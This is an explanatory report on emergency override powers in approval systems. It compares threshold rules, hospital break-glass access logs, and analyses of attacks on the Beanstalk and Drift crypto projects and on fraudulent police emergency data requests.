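# Emergency override powers: how a way out of deadlocked approval rules can become a way to seize control

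## Deadlock, capture and the emergency route between them

An emergency override is a faster or easier way to make a decision without meeting the usual approval threshold. That threshold is the number or share of people who must agree before a decision takes effect, such as five of seven key holders. Constitutions, hospital computer systems and blockchain organisations contain emergency overrides, and so do some of the measures that governments took or proposed over AI in 2026.

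An approval threshold can fail in two opposite ways. In a deadlock, too few people approve a decision the group needs. In a capture, one person or faction controls enough approvals to decide alone. An emergency override can break a deadlock, but it can also lead to capture.

### Why thresholds are high, and what that costs

The simplest threshold is two-person control, under which nobody can reach an asset alone. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written for Sandia National Laboratories, traces the practice to the protection of money, long before anyone applied it to nuclear missiles. The US standards agency NIST lists it in its catalogue of security controls as a defence against insiders, and suggests rotating the duty so that the same two people do not get the chance to collude. In the same entry, NIST tells organisations to consider the danger of waiting for a second person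 when public safety requires an immediate response.

When the stakes are higher, more people must approve. The root key, a cryptographic key at the top of the internet's naming system, is used to authenticate the records beneath it. The *KSK Key Management Policy* of IANA, the body that runs the top of that system, requires three of seven officers to activate the key. These officers come from organisations separate from the operators. Recovering certain backup material requires five of seven other holders, according to BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes*.

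Each extra approval a rule requires depends on one more person, who may be ill, asleep or careless. In 2025 the main association of academic cryptographers split the key to its election results among three trustees and required all three shares, so that no two trustees could collude. One trustee lost his share, and the association had to void the election and chose a two-of-three rule for the rerun (Schneier, 2025, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). The new rule tolerates one lost share but lets two trustees collude, which the first rule was meant to prevent.

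*Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (2025) gives a simple model of the same tradeoff. With a threshold τ, the owner can reach the funds with probability 1 − aτ²/2 and an attacker can with probability 1 − bτ²/2. Raising τ lowers both probabilities, and the best τ depends on the gap between b and a, which set how fast the attacker's and the owner's probabilities fall.

Even a temporary deadlock can do damage. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, timed 52 emergency interventions on blockchains, most of them responses to thefts in progress. Small fixed groups of key holders took a median of about 30 minutes to contain an incident, appointed councils took 60 to 90 minutes, and full votes took days to weeks. The key holders were faster than the councils but contained 38% of their cases, compared with 54% for the councils, though only nine cases involved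 a council. Still, some attacks finish within a single block of transactions, too quickly for any vote to stop them.

### The five parts of an override

Every emergency override has five parts, whether or not anyone wrote them down:

1. the trigger, a condition that must hold, or that someone must declare to hold
2. the person or body that declares it
3. the person or body that then uses the power
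4. what the power may do
5. how it ends

The list is adapted from one that constitutional scholars use. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a comparison of 351 constitutions, lists six questions. The extra one is who monitors whether the government's actions are legal. Monitoring can apply to any of the five parts, so this report treats it as a safeguard on an override rather than a part of one.

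IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) sets out an unusually explicit emergency route for the root key. It applies when the officers cannot attend a ceremony and the current signatures will expire before another date is possible, so the trigger depends largely on the calendar. The operator's own security staff identify the problem and coordinate the response, which means the same organisation declares the emergency and uses the emergency powers. The staff film the event, draw up attestations, drill open the safe deposit box if they cannot get the physical keys, and sign the pending request. The emergency ends when enough officers can travel again. They then hold an extraordinary ceremony, sign afresh and receive new keys to the box.

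So the number of outside officers who must be present drops from three to none. Three things protect the key in the meantime: a film, a narrow task, and the difficulty of hiding a drilled box.

An override differs from a lower ordinary threshold, such as the cryptographers' two-of-three rule, which applies every day and needs no trigger. It also differs from delegation, in which a group permanently hands a class of decisions to somebody. Delegation can still create an easier route around the approval rule. Scroll, a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, required nine of twelve council members to approve software upgrades but let its own team adjust operating settings through separate accounts. L2BEAT, a group that monitors such networks, reports in its review *Security Councils in Practice* (2026) that the team raised two fee multipliers over six days and users overpaid heavily.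 The council was not responsible for monitoring those settings and lacked the tools to do so.

Using an override also differs from breaking the rules. An administrator who forces a lock to save a life may be right to do so, but no rule gave them the power. Under the audited override in NIST's catalogue, an organisation decides beforehand which roles may bypass its access controls and under what conditions, and it records each use. The person who uses the override acts within the rules, so abuse of it can look lawful from outside, at least at first.

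### Seven key holders

How much capture does a given relief from deadlock cost? Take seven key holders, five of whom must sign. Each is unavailable with probability 20% and compromised, meaning under an attacker's control, with probability 5%. Suppose for now that what happens to one holder has no bearing on the others. The binomial formula then gives the chance that at least k of n holders are in a state that each is in with probability p:

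P(at least k) = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j holders out of n.

Deadlock occurs when three or more signers are away, because at most four can then sign. The rule works when two or fewer are away. Nobody is away with probability 0.8⁷ = 0.2097, exactly one is away with probability 7 × 0.2 × 0.8⁶ = 0.3670, and exactly two are away with probability 21 × 0.2² × 0.8⁵ = 0.2753. These add up to 0.8520, which leaves a 14.8% chance of deadlock.

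Capture needs at least five compromised holders. The probability of exactly five is 21 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95² = 0.0000059, the probability of exactly six is 7 × 0.05⁶ × 0.95 = 0.0000001, and the probability of seven is negligible. The total chance of capture is about 6 in a million.

If an emergency route lets any two holders make any change, deadlock requires six or seven absences, and its chance falls to 7 × 0.2⁶ × 0.8 + 0.2⁷ = 0.0004, or about 0.04%. But capture then requires only two compromised holders. The chance of at least two is 1 minus the chance of none or one, which is 1 − 0.95⁷ − 7 × 0.05 × 0.95⁶ = 1 − 0.6983 − 0.2573, or about 4.4%. The emergency route therefore makes deadlock about 400 times less likely and capture about 7,400 times more likely.

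The same sums for other thresholds give a sense of the price at each step:

| Approvals needed | Chance of deadlock | Chance of capture, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 7 | 79.0% | 0.0008 |
| 5 of 7 | 14.8% | 6 |
| 4 of 7 | 3.3% | 194 |
| 3 of 7 | 0.5% | 3,757 |
| 2 of 7 | 0.04% | 44,381 |

The emergency route lowers the probability of deadlock by 14.8 percentage points but raises that of capture by 4.4, so it does more good than harm only if a capture is less than about 3.3 times as harmful as a deadlock. Lowering the ordinary threshold from five to four reduces deadlock by 11.5 points and increases capture by less than 0.02, so it does more good than harm unless a capture is some 600 times as harmful. With these invented probabilities, slightly lowering the ordinary threshold is a much safer way to reduce deadlock.

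*The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (Buterin, 2025) applies this method to the councils that can overrule the automatic checks on networks like Scroll. Buterin assumes each member has a 10% chance of "breaking", meaning either signing the wrong thing or failing to sign the right one. A four-of-seven council then has a 0.27% chance of failing. A six-of-eight council has only a 0.0023% chance that enough members break to force a wrong answer, but a 3.8% chance that three or more break and so block a needed rescue.

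A trigger should improve the figures for the two-person route, which were calculated above as if any two holders could use it at any time. It helps less if the attacker can produce the trigger. If the route opens only in a deadlock, the attacker's two holders can stop answering. The ordinary route then needs all five of the others, and the chance that at least one of them is away, causing a deadlock, is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

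### When the holders fail together

The weakest assumption is that signers are compromised independently. *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (2026) proves that the same binomial sum caps an attacker's chances, but only under that assumption. The proof does not cover correlated errors, or honest signers who are tricked into approving a falsehood. Buterin likewise grants that council members have "common mode failures", since they may collude or fall to the same threat or hack.

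The example changes if the seven holders share a weakness. If there is a 1% chance that a single event compromises all seven approvals at once, such as malicious code in the screen on which they all read what they are signing, the chance of capture under the five-of-seven rule becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000006, or 1.0%. That is about 1,660 times the earlier figure. With the emergency route, the chance rises only from 4.4% to 5.4%. The risk grows by a far larger factor under the strict rule because that rule was strong only because five separate failures were unlikely. In the extreme case, where whatever compromises one holder compromises all, the chance of capture is 5% at any threshold.

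Thieves have long coerced the people who jointly control a vault. At the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow in 1983, an insider told robbers which two guards held the vault's keys and combinations, and the robbers threatened both men together. In Belfast in 2004, by Pedersen's account, a gang took hostages from the households of two Northern Bank officials who both had vault keys, and left with £26.5 million.

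In February 2025, attackers stole $1.46 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. Syed, Khan and Akrama (2026), in *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise*, recount that the attackers had compromised a developer's machine at the firm that supplied the approval software. The signers saw what looked like a routine transfer and approved a change that gave the attackers control of the wallet. The attackers used no violence and did not break the cryptography. Syed and colleagues add that safeguards that look separate can fail together if they share passwords or recovery secrets.

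Absences also come in clusters, and an emergency route that any two holders can use is useless when nobody can travel. In April 2020, IANA added a plan for an extended signing period. If staff foresee a long disruption, they produce extra signatures in advance at a regular ceremony with the usual officers present, which avoids a deadlock without lowering the threshold.

### The easiest route sets the strength

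A system with several routes to the same change is no harder to capture than its easiest route, because an attacker needs only one to work. In the example, anyone who controls five keys also controls two, so the five-of-seven rule adds no security once the two-person route is open. L2BEAT applies this principle in its ratings. To reach its Stage 1 grade, a network must ensure that, bugs aside, nobody can forge a withdrawal or block one indefinitely without compromising at least 75% of its council.

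The easiest route for an attacker is not always the one that requires the fewest signatures. The networks in L2BEAT's review speed up the emergency route in different ways. Arbitrum requires nine of twelve council members on both routes, but the emergency route skips a process of roughly 17 days, so nobody else has time to notice an attack. Taiko requires more signatures in an emergency, seven of nine instead of five of nine, but drops the delay and the token holders' veto.

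Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, was much closer to the two-of-seven route. The security firm BlockSec reported that any two of its five council members could take administrative actions that took effect immediately. In April 2026, attackers stole about $280 million after tricking the council into approving transactions weeks in advance, according to Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with 280 million* (2026).

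A second route can add almost no risk of a takeover. *Asynchronous Authentication* (2023) works out the best rule for a wallet with regular keys that can be lost or leaked, and spare keys that the owner loses 30% of the time but that never leak. The best rule accepts either a majority of the regular keys or any single spare. The owner can then get in with one spare, and the extra route doesn't help an attacker because the spares are assumed never to leak. Real keys that cannot leak are rare, but the result shows that an override's designer should look for keys that are very unlikely to leak, even if their owner often loses them.

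### Overuse, attack and seizure

Emergency routes go wrong in three ways that call for different defences. The most common is overuse by honest insiders. They are authorised to use the override and mean no harm, but because the normal route is slow, they gradually come to use the override routinely. Requiring extra signatures would slow them down, but checking afterwards whether the conditions for using the override were met addresses the problem more directly.

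The seven-key calculation measures only attacks by outsiders, in which someone with no right to the power steals it, or threatens or deceives the people who hold it. L2BEAT warns that the deception could include manufacturing urgency to rush a council into approving a malicious transaction.

The lawful holder of an emergency power can also seize control, without a stolen key or a forged signature, by using the power to escape the rules that granted it. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* records that some leaders have used a state of emergency to dissolve the legislature that was supposed to oversee them. Article 48 of the Weimar constitution is the best-known override to have ended in rule by decree. In *Emergencies*, a study of how governments respond to natural disasters, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) found more harm to basic human rights where a state of emergency was easier to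 call. Against a lawful holder, the number of keys matters less than who else must agree that the emergency exists, what the power cannot be used to do, and whether it ends without the holder's consent.

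## Break-glass access in hospitals and computer systems

Suppose a doctor is treating an unconscious patient and needs to know which drugs the patient takes. The hospital has the record, but the software blocks the doctor from opening it because the patient belongs to another department. Most hospital record systems let doctors override such a block through break-glass access, named after fire alarms that people set off by breaking a glass cover. The doctor gives a reason and reads the record immediately, and somebody checks later whether the reason was good.

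Hospital computers log each use, so hospitals offer unusually detailed evidence of what honest insiders do with an easy override.

### From denial to penalty

*Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* (Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, 2013) describes how the São João hospital in Porto controls access to genetic reports, which Portuguese law allows only a defined group of specialists to read. When anyone else tries to open a report, the software blocks it and shows a window that explains the law and the possible consequences of continuing. The user can then give up, or open the report by selecting one of two listed reasons or typing another. The software logs the access, and break-glass systems can also alert a responsible person by email, text message or phone.

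Break-glass access usually expires. Riksrevisjonen's *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler* (2014), an audit of four hospital trusts by Norway's national auditor, describes two overrides. An everyday override opens the records of patients who are on another ward or have gone home, and an emergency override opens any patient's record. The everyday override lasted one hour at Oslo University Hospital. At the University Hospital of North Norway, it lasted 24 hours and also opened the record to other staff for that time, although they had made no declaration themselves.

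Later, a reviewer reads the log and decides whether the user needed the record. If not, the employer can penalize the user. The University Hospital of North Norway registered 22 breaches involving patient records between 2011 and 2013. It dismissed two people and gave nine a written warning for these breaches.

In this sequence the doctor both declares the emergency and uses the power. Nobody else has to agree, so the only check on a false declaration comes afterwards.

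In the United States, the security rule under HIPAA, the main health privacy law, requires hospitals to have a procedure for obtaining necessary electronic records during an emergency. The rule lets hospitals choose the method, though Ferreira and colleagues read both HIPAA and British National Health Service documents as calling for break-glass access. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* proposes extending the idea beyond hospitals, using a card with a code that any responding clinician could scan. If the patient cannot consent, the clinician can choose a "Break Glass" option, again with a compulsory reason, an automatic log and a later review.

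Computer administrators use a cruder version when their normal accounts stop working. The organisation creates a powerful account in advance and stores its password on paper or a smart card, sometimes behind glass. It then watches for any use of the account and cleans up afterwards. Britive's *Break Glass Account Management Best Practices* (2024), vendor advice published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends keeping these accounts separate from ordinary administrator accounts and testing them regularly. It also recommends that different people initiate, approve and use the access where possible, and that users log in with more than a password. Requiring a second device and somebody else's approval makes the account harder to steal, but it can defeat the account's purpose, because the outage that disabled the normal accounts may disable those too.

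### Accountability in place of prevention

Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, explained the reasoning for letting people in first and checking later. Povey imagined an employee who comes in early to print a proposal before a deadline, finds that somebody has changed the printer's settings, and cannot find the administrator. A rule against employees editing the settings file makes sense on most days, but today it makes the employee miss the deadline. Povey argued that security systems rarely account for the risk of refusing access.

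Povey sorted users' actions into three kinds: legitimate actions, which the rules explicitly allow; dangerous actions, which they explicitly forbid; and questionable actions, which may be proper but need privileges that the user doesn't normally have. A conventional system blocks questionable actions, while an "optimistic" system permits and records them, and an administrator repairs the damage if they turn out to be improper.

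The approach assumes that users generally behave well, that they seldom need to do questionable things, and that an administrator can recover from the harm. Povey tried to guarantee recovery by technical means. Every operation that the system permits in this way must come with a second operation that returns the data to a valid state. The system must write both to a log that accepts new entries but no alterations. Povey built a prototype for Unix that intercepted programs' requests, logged them, and could restore files to their earlier state.

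Povey thought that accounting systems should keep strict prevention, because the risk of fraud outweighs the convenience, and that hospitals might do better with the optimistic approach, because their staff work together under time pressure. The optimistic approach suits changing a record better than reading one. An administrator can restore a deleted prescription but cannot make a curious colleague forget a diagnosis, so a later review of who read a record can only discourage future intrusions. In *Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record* (2015), Alassia, Benítez and colleagues at the Hospital Italiano in Buenos Aires accept that a hospital cannot abandon the optimistic approach altogether. They want to use it as little as possible, partly because a patient's confidentiality cannot be restored once it is lost.

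### Which rules give way

A break-glass account with full administrator rights overrides every rule at once. *Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass* (Brucker and Petritsch, 2009) proposes a more fine-grained method, in which a designer ranks the overrides and chooses the individual permissions each one grants.

They treat a policy as a set of rules that answers each request with "allow" or "deny". A policy p refines a policy q, written p ⊑ q, if q allows everything that p allows. Call the policy for normal days r. An emergency level is then any policy e that is different from r and satisfies

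r ⊑ e

An emergency level can add permissions to the normal ones but never removes any, so a doctor does not lose access to anything when the hospital declares a disaster. The software grants a request as an override if the normal policy, r, denies it and at least one currently active emergency level allows it.

The software tries r first and then the active levels, starting with those closest to r, and stops at the first one that allows the request. The user therefore gets the mildest override that allows the request, along with its attached duties, such as extra logging or a confirmation screen. If no active level allows the request, a final rule denies it.

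In the paper's example, only the owner of a medical record may update or delete it. A low emergency level lets every user read any record, and a higher level adds no other permissions. A doctor who asks to read a stranger's record must confirm the override, and the software logs it. If the same doctor asks to delete the record, the software blocks the request because no emergency level allows it.

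Nobody can override a rule if the designer leaves the action it forbids out of every level. The definition of an emergency level doesn't require this omission, since a policy that allows everything also satisfies it. A designer who includes such a policy has recreated the all-powerful account.

If the software cannot carry out a duty, for example because the log is unavailable, it must deny the request. This stops people from using the override unrecorded, but a broken logging server could lock out the doctor with the unconscious patient. Brucker and Petritsch also prefer a separate policy on who may switch emergency levels on and off. During a flood, for example, a crisis manager could declare the emergency by activating a level, and the staff could then use the override. A hospital that leaves a level active all year loses this separation between declaring an emergency and using the power,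 because each doctor then decides alone when an emergency exists.

### What the hospital logs contain

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined access logs from a Norwegian hospital record system. Staff used overrides so often and so widely that the researchers no longer considered them exceptions. Checking the log for misuse was infeasible because it was huge and staff had given ready-made or uninformative reasons for their overrides.

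A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, cites a study of access control in Norway in which 12,298 staff, about 45% of the users, had opened roughly half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves. The override's share of all accesses could be much lower, since a record counts whether staff used the override on it once or fifty times. Even so, an override that almost half the staff use is a routine part of their work.

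Eight years after Rostad and Edsberg's study, Riksrevisjonen found similar problems. Staff said that the preset reasons for access did not fit their work, and the software at all four trusts accepted any word or even a single character instead. Oslo University Hospital reported more than 100 million look-ups in patient records a year. The University Hospital of North Norway had carried out 45 log checks in three years, and St. Olavs Hospital in Trondheim estimated that it did about ten a year. All four trusts said that their methods were unsuited to catching staff who snooped, and the auditor concluded that catching them would be almost a matter of chance.

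The Buenos Aires hospital tried to reduce the volume by writing better rules. From July 2013, staff whose link to a patient met the rules could open the record directly, and everyone else had to give a reason in a pop-up window. Over the next year, Alassia and colleagues counted 20.5 million accesses, of which 15% needed a reason. That is much better than asking everyone, but it still leaves about 3.1 million reasons to review. At five minutes each, reviewing them all would take roughly 150 full-time staff.

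Reviewers would also have learned little from the reasons given. The hospital's staff typed about a million, and 52% of these were nonsense or abbreviations of uncertain meaning. Over the year, staff increasingly chose the option "patient under my care", which took two clicks, instead of typing a reason. Alassia and colleagues compare this to the way clinicians stop noticing alerts that appear too often. Being asked for a reason every time seems to have taught staff to give the quickest answer.

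### Why honest people overuse it

The reasons that did make sense suggest why staff used the override. In Buenos Aires, 19% of the typed reasons came from nutrition staff, 12% concerned referrals and 12% concerned billing. These people were doing routine work that the rules had missed, and the hospital planned new rules to cover it. Rostad and Edsberg likewise saw the informative reasons in their log as a starting point for meeting the same needs without an override.

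The same pattern appears among individual users in Porto. Between May 2009 and the end of 2012, people outside the authorised group made 91% of attempts to open genetic reports. One of the three heaviest users of the override chose "I belong to the authorised group" as the reason all 131 times. Another typed 124 times that they had requested the patient's test. Ferreira and colleagues suspect that the list of authorised people was out of date, or that the law did not match how doctors work.

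If so, the best way to reduce overuse is to widen normal access a little, much as lowering the ordinary threshold from five to four was the safer fix in the example of the seven key holders. But wider access carries its own risk. Riksrevisjonen also found that some staff had far more normal access than their jobs required. At St. Olavs, physiotherapists, nutritionists and pharmacists in the general hospital could open psychiatric records without any override. Someone with that much access can snoop without having to declare a reason, and the look-up is then logged among millions of others.

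The Porto warning deterred people. Those outside the authorised group gave up after seeing it in 2,537 of 5,608 attempts, or 45%. In the 18 months before the hospital introduced the warning, such people opened about 16 reports a month for every thousand in the database, compared with about 9 afterwards. These rates are rough because the number of reports grew throughout. The logs don't record why people gave up. Some were presumably curious colleagues, but others may have been doctors who needed the report and looked for it elsewhere or did without.

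### When a later review deters

The most direct evidence that review changes behaviour comes from a large American academic medical centre. In 2018 its monitoring software flagged 444 employees who had opened records without permission, and the centre emailed 219 of them the same night. The email said that they had opened a patient's record without a known work-related purpose and that unauthorised access was a privacy violation. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, report that 2% of this group opened records without permission again within the seven-month trial, compared with 40% of those who received no email. The centre disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so the email reduced repeat violations without any disciplinary action.

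The trial's findings have limits. The paper describes the choice of recipients as random but calls the trial nonrandomised, and one of its authors worked for a company that sells such monitoring. The trial also measured only repeat offences. In the group without a warning, 313 of the 326 repeats involved the same patient as the first time, which suggests that people were returning to the record of somebody they knew. The email stopped people who received it from going back, but only after they had already looked once. It also arrived within hours, from software that checked every access, so a hospital that examines 15 logs a year cannot expect the same result.

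Most of the other conditions therefore depend on the override being used rarely. Helse Bergen, another of the Norwegian trusts, kept its emergency override separate from the everyday one and usually gave it only to doctors. It told the auditor that it reviewed the emergency log every month but checked other logs only sporadically. Software can also reduce how much of a large log people need to review. Stark, Gewald and colleagues (2018), in *Misuse of 'Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals*, sorted more than 60,000 accesses at a university medical centre into plausible and questionable, so that the data protection officer could concentrate on the questionable ones instead of drawing random samples.

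The log must also identify the right person. *Fact sheet 14*, a Norwegian guidance document, requires logins strong enough for the records to show who actually had access. In three of the four Oslo departments that Riksrevisjonen tested, staff had lent one another their usernames and passwords. A reviewer there could have a complete, unaltered log and still accuse the wrong nurse. The threat of dismissal also doesn't deter an outsider who uses a stolen password.

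It is hard to find a reviewer who is both independent and informed enough to judge. St. Olavs had heads of department review access because only they could realistically judge whether a member of staff had needed a record. Across the four trusts, however, clinic and department heads also granted access, so they may be reviewing their own decisions or subordinates they rely on. An outsider has no such stake but may not be able to tell whether someone opened a record for a consultation or out of curiosity.

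Patients are an exception, since they are independent of the staff and often know who had a reason to look. Norway's public health portal now shows them who viewed their data, when and for what stated reason, with a delay of about a week, according to Helsenorge's *How health data about you is shared*. This seems sensible, since St. Olavs told the auditor that the snooping it had uncovered came to light through specific suspicions and tips from patients. Even a patient who was unconscious can check the log after recovering. However, patients can check only their own records, and an administrator's emergency login to a server may not involve any patient's records.

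### When the user also controls the review

Everything so far applies only to users who answer to somebody else. But a system administrator or the head of an organisation may control the log or choose who reads it.

The log in Povey's design accepts no alterations, but an administrator with full control of a machine can often replace the software that enforces this. Administrators also decide which users may take questionable actions, and afterwards whether those actions were reasonable. This works for the employee with the broken printer, but an administrator who uses the override judges their own actions.

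Sending each log entry at once to a computer that other people run helps by putting the evidence out of the user's reach. Sending the alert to several people whom the user cannot dismiss also helps. Even then, a perfect record achieves little if everyone who can act on it depends on the person it incriminates. A hospital director who reads a rival's file still faces patients, regulators and courts outside the hospital. IMY's *Systematic follow-ups of logs*, guidance from the Swedish privacy regulator, tells all care providers to follow up their logs systematically, so a Swedish director who quietly stopped the reviews would be failing a duty that outsiders can enforce.

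Limits fixed in advance are more reliable than penalties because nobody needs the courage to enforce them afterwards. In Brucker and Petritsch's model, an action that isn't included in any emergency level stays forbidden no matter who declares the emergency, as long as that person cannot rewrite the levels. Similarly, access that expires automatically after an hour ends even if the user wants to keep it.

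No level of emergency access should therefore let anyone alter the log, replace the reviewer, or change the rules of the override, because these actions would disable the later check. A doctor who opens the wrong record does limited, though permanent, harm and must still explain it. Someone who succeeds even once in using an emergency to change who reviews emergencies can avoid having to explain that use or any later one.

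## Attacks that came through the emergency route

The hospital staff who overused break-glass access had some right to be in the system. Emergency routes also attract outsiders, who need only the easiest way in, because a route built for speed usually lacks some of the checks on the normal one.

### A majority borrowed for one transaction

Beanstalk was a project on the Ethereum blockchain that issued a digital coin, the Bean, with a target price of one dollar. People who deposited assets with the project could vote on proposals to change its software, and larger deposits gave them more votes. The software automatically carried out any proposal that passed, even one that moved the deposits.

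*Hack Analysis*, by gmhacker.eth, uses the code to show that a proposal could pass in two ways. The ordinary function, "commit", needed a simple majority and worked only after voting had closed. *Beanstalk Flash Loan Governance Exploit*, LancerShield's brief summary of the attack, gives the ordinary wait as seven days. The emergency function, "emergencyCommit", needed two-thirds of the votes but worked while voting was still open, provided the proposal was at least a day old. Nobody had to declare an emergency to use it.

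On 16 April 2022, an attacker submitted two proposals. One would transfer the project's funds to the attacker, and the other would send $250,000 in Beans to Ukraine's official cryptocurrency donation address. The attacker did not yet have the votes to pass either.

The votes came from a flash loan, which a borrower must repay within the same blockchain transaction. If the borrower fails to repay, the whole transaction is void, so the lender can safely lend enormous sums to a stranger without security. On 17 April, the attacker carried out these steps in one transaction:

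1. borrow about $1 billion in dollar-linked coins from the lending service Aave, and about $44 million in other coins from two exchanges
2. convert the coins into assets that Beanstalk accepted and deposit them, which gave the attacker 79% of the votes, by Halborn's count
3. call emergencyCommit, which counted those votes and carried out the transfer
4. convert the assets back, repay the loans with a fee, and keep the remainder

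CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* puts the loss at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at $76 million. Much of the difference was in Beans, whose price fell 90% right after the attack, according to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*.

The two-thirds requirement looks stricter than a simple majority, but it did little against borrowed votes. Suppose votes are proportional to dollars deposited, which simplifies Beanstalk's rules somewhat. If everyone else has deposited D, an attacker who wants a share s of the votes must deposit

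X = D × s / (1 − s)

The attacker's $1.04 billion bought 79%, so D was about $280 million. A simple majority would have required a loan of $280 million. The two-thirds requirement doubled that to $560 million, but the attacker had to hold the loan for only one transaction. A 90% requirement would have taken $2.5 billion, perhaps more than the lenders had available, but honest depositors could almost never have met it either.

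The ordinary route required a smaller majority but was safe from this attack, because it carried out a proposal only after voting had closed, and a flash loan must be repaid within a single transaction. To win an ordinary vote, the attacker would have needed to keep a deposit in place while other people could see it and respond.

The emergency route put its one-day wait at the wrong point, between the proposal and the vote, and the transfer followed the vote immediately. During that day, the proposal looked odd but seemed to have little chance of passing. Blockworks reported that the developers later told a public meeting they had seen the proposal and found it "very strange", but had not realised that an attack was in progress.

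Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* traces the fault to counting votes at execution instead of at a fixed earlier time. A count from the day before would have excluded the borrowed deposit. Beanstalk went further and replaced its voting software with a multisignature account, which acts only when a set number of key holders have signed.

### Two signatures and no delay

An attacker can't use a flash loan to gain control of a council's keys, but can deceive the people who hold them. Drift, the Solana trading platform with the two-of-five council, lost about $280 million this way in April 2026.

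Drift called this group its Security Council, which suggests an emergency body. Lewellen's guide for the security firm OpenZeppelin lists emergency response, such as pausing operations or making urgent upgrades, among such a council's main duties. Drift's council had a broader job. CoinDesk's *Solana DEX Drift to Airdrop 100M Tokens in Weeks* (2024) described its authority over software upgrades as "basically, day-to-day control". In its newsletter, Drift (2024) assigned "major decisions" to a separate vote of token holders and "operational efficiency" to the council. By April 2026 the council could appoint a new administrator, open markets, choose price sources and change withdrawal limits, according to BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026).

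So the council's power was a standing delegation, much faster than the token holders' vote, rather than an emergency override in the strict sense. It had no trigger, and council members could use it on any day for ordinary business. If anything, that made it easier to attack, because the thieves did not have to invent an emergency.

The attackers spent about six months preparing. In *Inside the Drift Exploit*, Choudhury (2026) says that people posing as a trading firm met Drift's contributors at conferences, deposited more than $1 million of their own money and asked well-informed questions about the product. One contributor opened the group's code repository, which contained malicious code, and another installed the group's test version of a wallet app. Choudhury, who works for a company that sells security monitoring, thinks these probably gave the attackers the access or information they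 needed to reach the signers.

A signed Solana transaction normally expires after about 90 seconds if nobody submits it. A feature called a durable nonce keeps the signature valid until somebody cancels it, which helps people who sign offline. By 23 March, the attackers had apparently got two council members to sign such transactions, probably by misrepresenting what the transactions did. Drift moved to a new council account on 27 March because the council's membership had changed, and this made the collected signatures useless. Within three days the attackers had new ones. BlockSec suggests that the changeover may have helped the attackers, since signers expect administrative requests during one.

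The new account had no timelock, a compulsory delay before an approved change takes effect. It is less clear what delay applied before. Choudhury writes that the move removed an earlier delay, "typically 24 to 72 hours", but that range may describe common practice rather than Drift's own setting. BlockSec reports only that the delay was zero on the day of the theft, and Drift has not confirmed an earlier figure. The attackers had collected their first signatures before the move, so they were either prepared to wait through a delay or did not expect one.

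On 1 April, about a minute after Drift's staff made a routine test withdrawal, the attackers submitted two stored transactions. The first created a proposal to give them administrative control and added one approval. The second added another approval and carried out the proposal. As administrators, the attackers listed a nearly worthless token of their own as collateral, inflated its price and raised the withdrawal limits that would have slowed them down. They then made 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes. BlockSec counted $285.3 million in losses, and Drift later reported $295.7 million.

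More than a week passed between the first signatures and the theft, but the defenders could make little use of it because the attackers kept the signed transactions to themselves. The defenders could have noticed only that somebody was creating the nonce accounts on the blockchain. A timelock would have delayed the change after the approvals became public, so anyone watching could have seen that Drift was about to change its administrator. *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit* (c4lvin, 2026) recommends a delay of at least 48 hours for such changes. By c4lvin's timeline, Drift publicly told users to stop depositing about two hours after the attack began, so even a much shorter delay might have been enough if somebody had been watching for the handover.

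Drift has since promised to enforce timelocks on all critical administrative actions, with immediate alerts, which will delay changes before they take effect. It will also stop its signers from using durable nonces, so their approvals will expire quickly.

### Police emergencies that criminals declare

American technology companies usually release a customer's data to the police only after receiving a subpoena or a search warrant. KrebsOnSecurity (2022), a security news site, reported that criminals had learned to use an exception called the emergency data request. Any police force can send one to request the immediate release of data without a warrant, on the grounds that somebody's life is in danger. Gizmodo reported that these requests also skip the internal review that companies give to ordinary ones.

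A police officer who sends a technology company an emergency data request both declares the emergency and receives the data, much as a doctor does with break-glass access. Unlike a hospital, which knows its doctors, the company sees an email from a police address. Criminals broke into police and government email accounts and sent fake requests from them. The chat platform Discord complied with one, and Apple and Meta reportedly did too, according to Route Fifty's *Compromised Email Behind Fake Emergency Data Requests* (2022). Some hackers sold forged requests as a service.

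Route Fifty gives the number of US police organisations as about 18,000, and an attacker needs an account at only one of them. Suppose that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having a hacked account at a given moment, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9999¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ = 0.83

or 83%. If the chance for each is 1 in 1,000, it is practically certain. The probabilities are invented, but an emergency route that accepts a declaration from any of 18,000 bodies depends on the most careless of them.

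The fraud continued after companies knew about it. In November 2024 the FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) warned companies about requests from hacked government email accounts, and KrebsOnSecurity (2024) reported that more sellers were offering stolen police logins on criminal forums. Schneier on Security's *Criminals Exploiting FBI Emergency Data Requests* (2024) reported that companies had handed over usernames, email addresses and phone numbers.

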